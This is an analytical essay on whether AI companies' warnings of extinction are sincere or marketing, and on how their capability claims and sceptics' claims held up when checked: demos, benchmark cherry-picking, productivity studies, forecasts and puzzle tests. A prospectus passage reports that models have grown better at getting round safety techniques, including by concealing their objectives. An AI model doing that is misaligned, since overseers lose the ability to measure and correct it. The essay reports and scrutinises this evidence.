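Still, a warning can raise a company's value, because a technology that could end the world must be very powerful. Suppose investors think a share will be worth $300 if the company's technology proves extremely powerful and $100 if it doesn't, and they give the first outcome a 30 percent chance. They will pay $160. Then a researcher persuades them that the technology has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and they raise the chance that it is extremely powerful to 50 percent. That 50 percent includes the 10 percent in which everyone dies and the shares are worth nothing, so they will pay 0.4 × $300 + 0.5 × $100 = $170.

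With these numbers, the warning raises the share price if the increase in the perceived chance of great power is more than one and a half times the perceived chance of extinction. That is easy when investors are sceptical. If they already thought great power 90 percent likely, the share would have been worth $280, and even a warning that made them certain of it would lower the price to $270. The sales-pitch theory therefore predicts that warnings will be most useful to companies early on, before investors are convinced.

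GPT-2 fits the early part of this pattern. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model, which wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version, saying that people might misuse it. Journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, and in November OpenAI released the full model, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Few people would now think GPT-2 dangerous. These events are consistent with a publicity stunt, but also with caution from people who had never released such a model and didn't know what would happen.

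Anthropic's Mythos models are a better test of this argument. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the company had not released Mythos widely and had used it with partners to find and close security holes. Software firms can check whether the holes are real, so the danger Anthropic cites for the restriction is much less speculative than the one OpenAI cited in 2019. Restricting a model can still be good business, since access becomes a privilege and a company short of computing power couldn't have served everyone anyway.

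A reputation for worrying about AI's dangers also helps a company recruit. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Coxon joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. If researchers like him are scarce, a company benefits from sounding as worried as they are.

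### Who worries for nothing

Many people who warn about AI earn nothing from it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's models possible, left Google in May 2023 and has warned about extinction since. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* quotes the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published that month: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Heads of the leading AI companies signed it, but so did many university researchers with no company to promote.

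The worry is also much older than the companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it stayed docile enough to control. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Seymour himself says such fears were part of the reason. So the companies can't have invented the belief to promote themselves, though they may well have found it useful afterwards.

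In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot explains warnings of AI doom without appealing to marketing. Thelot compares them to religious stories about the end of the world, in which chaos gives way to peace, and finds them more interesting as a sign of old anxieties than as a guide to policy. The resemblance may explain why the story spreads so easily, but it doesn't help decide whether the story is true, because a nuclear war would also resemble the Book of Revelation.

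### What the warnings cost

If warnings of extinction helped sell shares, a company would put them prominently in its prospectus. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic does warn that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and admits that people inside the company share the concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 and calls them perhaps the wildest any company going public has disclosed. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline. It warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

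Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger for investors, and points out that the same document mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice. Both judgments can be true, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild beside those of Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Anthropic would have reason to say less about extinction if investors were already convinced that the technology was powerful.

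The State of AI argues that Anthropic talked about existential risk for years with little consequence, and that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for what it says there. That is true, but shareholders sue over the risks a company left out and hardly ever because it listed too many, so lawyers have good reason to include extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked six weeks earlier how the lawyers would word that risk. The specific admissions about concealment and measurement are better evidence than the general one about the risk to humanity.

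Some of Anthropic's caution has also hurt the company. In February 2026, after it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal duty to the public could also lead some investors to pay less for its shares.

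On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own warnings contributed to the order, but a company that keeps calling its products dangerous makes such an order easier to defend. Anyone who suspects regulatory capture could answer that licensing will eventually favour large firms over small ones, but the immediate effect on Anthropic was that its best products were unavailable for 19 days.

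Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the third quarter, so the company could evidently afford the costs. Its leaders could have avoided the fight with the Pentagon by agreeing, so their refusal is strong evidence that they mean what they say about surveillance and weapons. It is weaker evidence that they mean what they say about extinction, which wasn't part of the dispute.

### Telling a warning from a pitch

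Actions that cost a company money are better evidence than anything it says about its feelings, and Anthropic's record on extinction risk is mixed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally implied that it would pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how the company loosened the policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades AI companies, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The policy had always let Anthropic revise its commitments if competitors declined to match them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone.

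Loosening a promise under competition looks bad for Anthropic, but it doesn't distinguish belief from salesmanship very well. A sincere company might do the same, on the theory that stopping would leave the field to less careful rivals. Resisting rules that bound its rivals equally would be more telling, since such rules would remove that excuse. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI gather, collects accusations that Anthropic resisted such rules. It says the company opposed mandatory safety plans, independent agencies and penalties that apply before any harm occurs, while cultivating an image as a supporter of oversight.

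Jones suspects the companies of wanting regulation, and the forum post accuses Anthropic of fighting it. Both could be right if a company wants rules it already meets and no others. Testing this would mean checking, for each bill the company lobbied on, whether the rules it supported would have required it to change anything.

Private documents would be even better evidence. Emails showing that executives timed a warning to a funding round, or privately dismissed a danger they described in public, would nearly settle the matter against them. Records of the same fears in meetings that investors were never meant to hear about would be strong evidence in their favor. Without such documents, outsiders can compare what a company tells different audiences. They can also check whether it releases a restricted model after someone fixes the problem it named or only after a rival launches something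 similar.

Even a complete answer would show only what the companies believe. Hubinger could be sincere about his 10 percent estimate and still be wrong, and a cynical marketing department could be right by accident. We can't check his estimate in time for the result to be useful, but we can check several of the claims it rests on, such as whether models hide their objectives during testing. Testers with no financial stake in the company can investigate those claims directly, without first judging anyone's commercial motives.

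## What happened when companies' capability claims were checked

Outsiders who check AI companies' claims often find a real result described misleadingly, and they rarely find an invented one. The company has usually left out how its staff produced the result. In several cases a later model has made the original claim true, which can happen within months.

### Demonstrations and announcements

In December 2023 Google launched its Gemini models with a six-minute video. In it, Gemini appears to chat aloud with a man about what it sees as he draws a duck, hides a ball of paper under a cup and makes hand gestures. Bloomberg soon reported that Google's staff had in fact given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts, and had added the voices later. In one scene Gemini seems to watch three gestures and recognise rock, paper, scissors. The actual prompt, which Google published in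 an article for developers, showed all three gestures at once and included the hint that it was a game. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but it didn't mention the stills or the typing.

The model did recognise the game, but the video made it look faster and easier to use than it was. Speed and ease are a large part of what a customer would pay for. By 2025 Google offered a version of Gemini that could talk with people about what their phone's camera was showing.

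A change of wording made one of OpenAI's announcements about mathematics an embarrassment. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists about 1,200 of Paul Erdős's problems as open or solved. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Sawhney was using ChatGPT to search the literature when it found a paper that had already solved one of the problems listed as open. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from his university to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find overlooked solutions to nine more.

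According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then described the problems as "previously unsolved". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, describes the reaction. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a paper with the solution. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote, "This is embarrassing." The post came down, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Hassabis runs a rival lab and had a reason to criticise OpenAI, but anyone could look up the papers Bloom meant.

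Bloom also said GPT-5's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without being described as something else. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since that October, mostly by finding old papers.

People with nothing to sell made the same mistake. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a Cambridge undergraduate named Kevin Barreto announced on Christmas morning that he and his friend Liam Price had got a language model to solve an Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977, and Barreto acknowledged the mistake. So OpenAI's error doesn't need a commercial explanation, although a company vice president has more colleagues who could check a claim before it is posted.

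By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that running Gemini on 700 problems marked open had produced four new solutions and nine rediscoveries of forgotten ones. Rediscoveries of this kind had embarrassed OpenAI, but the DeepMind team identified them as such.

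On 20 May 2026, seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It published the proof with comments from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, "without any hesitation". The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August included solutions to three more Erdős problems.

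Bloom then helped measure how often models solve such problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 conjectures, which Bloom had picked from his list as the hardest and most interesting still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture. An attempt could cost up to $300 and run for up to 72 hours, and a solution counted only if the proof checker Lean accepted it. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3 percent, and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom call companies' announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

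Their test probably somewhat understates what the models can do. A model can find a good argument but use up the budget translating it into Lean, and a company can spend far more than $300 on a famous problem. Still, someone who spends $300 on a hard problem should expect to get nothing. Bloom nevertheless agrees that AI's solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including the one about unit distances, are "a watershed moment". His view is better evidence than OpenAI's praise for its own models, because he corrected the company in 2025.

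### Test scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed the bar exam, which Americans take to become lawyers, with a score in about the top 10 percent. The score of 298 out of 400 was comfortably a pass. But in 2024 Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, found that the percentile came from a comparison with people who had sat the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July. He estimated that GPT-4 would have scored at about the 62nd percentile among people sitting the exam for the first time, and at about the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, it would have scored at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

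A program that did as well as a typical new lawyer on a written exam was still remarkable in 2023. But the company's headline claim was furthest from Martínez's estimate on the essays, the part of the exam that would have mattered most to a law firm deciding whether to let GPT-4 draft its letters.

A company can also report a correct score and still mislead, if it took the test many times and published only the best result. Imagine a model that answers 70 percent of a certain kind of question correctly. Its developer makes ten copies, gives each a different set of 100 questions, and gets these scores:

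63, 66, 67, 69, 70, 70, 71, 73, 74, 77

The copies are identical, so their scores differ only by chance. The developer publishes the score of 77 percent. A rival with a better model, whose true score is 74 percent, takes the test once, scores 74 percent and comes second.

If test scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of *σ*, the best score among several identical copies of a model will on average exceed the true score by about 0.56*σ* for two copies, 1.54*σ* for ten and 2.0*σ* for 27. On a 100-question test with a true rate of 70 percent, *σ* is about 4.6 points, so the best of ten copies will typically score about 77 percent.

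*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena over three months before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where anyone can type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and each model's score is calculated from the votes. Its organisers allowed a few companies to enter many versions at once and keep the scores of the weaker ones private. Google tested ten in the same period, and the researchers found no university lab that tested any.

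Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much scores vary by chance. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models between them. On Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52 percent of the votes, but it can move a model several places up the ranking. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

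The copies' scores had margins of error of about ±20 points, so *σ* was about 10. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one would be real. If their true quality varied as much as luck did, the top scorer would score about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would disappear in a new test. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so their live experiment is more convincing.

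Choosing the version that scores best also tailors a model to Arena. Meta publicised Llama 4 as second on the leaderboard, but the version ranked there was an "experimental" one tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked much lower once the site added it. Companies also learn from the questions that Arena's visitors ask, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of Arena's data. A model they trained on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent of its contests on a test resembling Arena, compared with 23.5 percent for a model trained without any, but it gained little on other tasks.

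The lead researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and has an interest in ranking higher. They disclose this conflict of interest, which hardly affects the finding that one model got two scores. Arena's organisers disputed some of their conclusions. The researchers recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once, perhaps to three.

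Readers of most published tests can't judge whether a model's lead is luck. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a 100-question benchmark, a three-point gap between two models is less than half the standard deviation of the difference, so headlines about one model overtaking the other may be based on noise.

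Bean and colleagues are more concerned with whether benchmarks measure what they are named for. About a fifth of the papers didn't define what they were testing, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many borrowed questions from other benchmarks or from human exams, which can make scores misleading. For example, the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

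The review has its own weaknesses. Pairs of experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, and the team used a language model to narrow down the articles. Companies now also publish results on newer tests with longer tasks. The finding about statistics is the most reliable, since a reader can see whether a paper includes error bars.

### Time saved

Companies that sell coding tools say the tools make programmers faster. In one much-quoted experiment, programmers with GitHub's Copilot were 56 percent faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the task was to write a very basic web server in JavaScript. Few programmers spend their days writing these, and the model had probably seen many examples in training.

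Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial on real programming work. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks, each taking about two hours, that they wanted to do on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a random draw with even odds decided whether the programmer could use AI. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the draw, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

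The researchers divided the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it and subtracted 1. A negative result means AI saved time.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' own forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor that fewer than half of them had used before. The researchers warned that several causes of the slowdown were specific to people who know a big, demanding project very well, and that later models might do better even on that kind of work.

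Larger experiments with a wider range of programmers found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials that Microsoft, Accenture and another large company had run with 4,867 developers. Developers given an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. Microsoft sells such an assistant, but it chose at random who got one, which limits how far its commercial interest could affect the result. The trials counted finished tasks, though, and people can finish more tasks by making each one smaller.

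To update its original result, METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Ten developers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

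This problem may have affected the first trial as well. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes a participant not submitting important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The same programmer could believe in a slowdown in early 2025 but found it much harder to believe a few months later. The 19 percent figure is therefore an old result from an unusual group and can't be treated as a fact about AI coding tools in general.

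The gap between how fast programmers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked is more likely to last. It is directly relevant to customer testimonials and to surveys like the one in which Anthropic's staff reported saving a lot of time. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two figures differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day has worked much faster, but may never have needed the chart.

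METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents estimated on at least two questions that their value had increased by ten times or more. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were overstating the increase. The survey had its own selection problem, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR concludes that gains of this average size are plausible, but people might give lower numbers if they thought for longer.

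### More code, a little more software

Companies that buy coding tools mostly want finished products, so Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work beyond the writing of code in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI.

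| Measure of output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions published for people to use) | 30% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the tools because about 40 points of the 180 percent come from agents that work unattended. These agents can't publish software themselves, and Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for them. Without these agents, the gap is still wide, at 140 percent versus 30 percent.

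Demirer and colleagues explain it by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Suppose that code and human work matter equally at some stage and the amount of human work stays the same. If AI multiplies the code by *x*, the formula gives

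output = ((*x*⁻³ + 1) / 2)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times as much code, output rises by 24 percent. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26 percent. By this reasoning, a company that already has plenty of AI-written code will gain more from speeding up reviews than from buying a better code-writing model, unless that model can also do the reviewing.

The researchers also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared from 2025, with a sharp rise in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't increase in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or users take a long time to find good ones, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The data also don't cover the large amount of software that businesses write for their own use, and some businesses may be getting much more out of the tools than the app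 store figures reflect.

The results are observational, so enthusiastic developers may have adopted AI just as they were about to work harder. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching people on their earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. This bias would have inflated the estimates, so it isn't a reason to think 30 percent is too low.

### Dated forecasts

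Executives' predictions are easy to check when they include a date and a quantity. In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025.

In February 2026 METR put the share of GitHub commits that came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, at about 4 percent. AI's total share was certainly higher, because programmers use other tools and don't always label AI's contribution. But if commits are a fair measure, other tools would have had to contribute more than 20 times as much as Claude Code for the total to reach 90 percent. Amodei's forecast was badly wrong if it was about the world's code.

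Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code was more accurate within AI companies. He said in October 2025 that it was already true at Anthropic, and a year later AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. He may have mistaken what was about to happen at his own company for what would happen everywhere, which is an easy mistake for people at AI companies to make.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much programmers' work has changed. Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool that Demirer and colleagues studied produced about 17 times as many lines of code. If such a developer typed as many lines as before, AI would have written 94 percent of the code. Amodei's forecast would then be true of that developer, even though the developer would release only about 30 percent more software.

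Other well-known forecasts have had mixed fortunes.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed. In November 2026 the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met, mainly in programming |
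| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Missed in general, roughly met at some AI companies |
| Sam Altman, June 2025: systems that can work out new insights will probably arrive | End of 2026 | Met, in mathematics |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent | 2030 | Too early to score |

Five famous forecasts are too few to show whether executives are good at forecasting, and people tend to remember the bold ones. Several are also worded in ways that make them hard to disprove. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, so nothing that happened that year could have proved him wrong. If executives gave probabilities, outsiders could check whether the things they called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. Without probabilities, a listener has to guess whether "may" means a 10 percent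 chance or a 90 percent chance.

Altman's forecast about new insights, the one that clearly came true, required only that the best model succeed at least once. Of the two that missed, Musk's required AI to match people across the board, and Amodei's required it to spread through a whole industry within months. This suggests more caution about forecasts of broad ability or rapid adoption.

### Papers and disclosure

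Research papers supply much of the evidence that companies quote, and they contain exaggerated claims too. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes software for measuring how far a claim goes beyond the evidence in the same paper. The study used 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to the leading machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Eight language models picked out the evidence for each claim and scored it from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the reviewers' comments on the paper.

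One example compares several wordings of a claim from a real paper, with the evidence unchanged. The version that said the researchers' "observations suggest" an effect scored 0.1 for overstatement, while the one that said "we formally prove" it scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. Across the collection, the more overstated claims used words such as "will", "fully" and "exactly" more often.

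James and colleagues don't estimate what share of machine-learning papers oversell their results. Their scores also need caution because two experts rated only 30 claims, and their agreement with the software was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study included only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall mark, which may leave out the most disputed ones. The software could still help a journalist or investor who has a hundred abstracts and time to read five of the papers, and James and colleagues recommend using a high score only as a reason to look more closely.

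A company's papers usually don't contain enough information to check its claims. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, such as the data they used and the risks they tested for. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) report in *Frontier Lag*, citing the 2026 AI Index, that the average score fell from 58 to 40. The transparency index's compilers had added new questions and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became that much more secretive. But claims are harder to check when companies disclose little. Neither Meta nor Chatbot Arena had announced how many private versions Meta was testing, and Singh and colleagues learned that there were 27 only by collecting thousands of the site's anonymous contests and working out which company's model was behind each name.

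## What happened when sceptics' claims were checked, and what sceptics gain

A company that tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best score exaggerates how good its product is. Academic researchers can understate what AI can do, usually without meaning to, by testing an outdated model and drawing conclusions about "AI". In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how common this is.

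### Old models and conclusions about "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303. A language model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that tested a named model on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when its researchers ran the test. For this they used an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

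The median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best available. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the median paper's model was about ten months out of date when it was tested. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. In 2025, 810 of 8,775 papers apparently tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, though most of those said only "ChatGPT", which the researchers' software assumed meant an old version.

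The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Only 18 percent of the papers they could read in full gave a test date, so for the rest they assumed a date 180 days before publication. If they assume a year instead, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, and if they assume no delay, it rises to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months. That is the firmest figure, although researchers who record their dates may also choose the models they test more carefully.

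Elicitation matters as well as age. Many newer models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Among the papers testing such models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21 percent stated whether the mode was on. To show how much poor elicitation can lower a score, they start from 80.8 percent on a programming benchmark and estimate that nine downgrades, such as taking away tools, would cut it to about 10 percent. The estimate is very rough, because only three of the nine steps use scores from that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model.

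About 52.5 percent of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23 percent a year. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at ECG interpretation" can't tell from that sentence whether the researchers tested the best model or a cheap one with its reasoning switched off.

Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to test models further behind the newest ones than other papers did, but found no significant difference. Researchers who praise AI also test old models, so the finding does not support the suspicion that critics choose weak models to get the failures they want.

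The main limitation is that Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests. "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," they write, and a newer model might fail in the same way. They also estimate that their search missed about 40 percent of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked. They offer journals a reporting checklist and readers a tool for looking up a paper's lag, so they benefit if others think the problem is serious. However, they registered their main analyses in advance and reported the result that went against them.

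Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) reports that Oxford researchers found AI often gave people wrong health advice. The journalist Kevin Roose pointed out that they had tested only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and by then ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2. But according to Axios, the advice was wrong mostly because of how people asked their questions. People may also forget to mention a symptom to a newer model, which will then do better only if it asks.

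### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning, the method behind language models, trains large networks of simple units on examples. Marcus relied on examples and other people's research rather than new experiments. OpenAI's researchers had found that language models improved predictably as they grew. Marcus replied that this pattern might not last, and that bigger models were becoming more fluent but not more trustworthy. When he and Ernest Davis asked GPT-3 to continue a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank it and died.

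He wanted hybrid systems that would combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules that ordinary software follows.

The title of Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong as a forecast. Models kept improving, and by 2026 they were proving famous conjectures. Marcus was more cautious in the essay itself, writing only that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns" again. Nobody can test his claim about general intelligence until someone builds it, so it is as hard to refute as a promoter's promise with no date.

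Marcus's complaint about trust has held up better. Four years later, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy had improved much faster than their reliability. Marcus was also right about Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast. Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. After those five years, Marcus wrote that AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

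The evidence on hybrids, which combine neural networks with rule-following programs, is mixed. The most trusted mathematical results of 2026 came from language models working with Lean, a rule-following program of the kind Marcus had in mind. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 research-level mathematics questions. It solved 90 when it could run computer code, but only 68 when it couldn't and spent its budget on repeated web searches. So combining the two approaches works, as Marcus expected. But developers achieved this by training ever larger networks that learned to use ordinary software, a path he had doubted would go much further.

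### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They worried that models had already seen the questions in ordinary mathematics benchmarks, so they used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

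Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy then dropped to almost nothing. They did no better when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, a full list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the models' 64,000-token output limit. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he admits that he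 ran too few trials for a firm result. That program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it.

The Apple team then dropped the impossible crossings and every Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks, but defended the rest. In the ten-disk puzzle, the first wrong move usually came within about 100 moves, long before a model ran out of space. In River Crossing, models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

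Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. Given only solvable crossings, the model got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, though it struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to rule out answer length as the cause, and the model still had trouble at around eight disks. Lawsen was therefore mostly right about River Crossing, and Apple's researchers were mostly right that the models failed at Hanoi.

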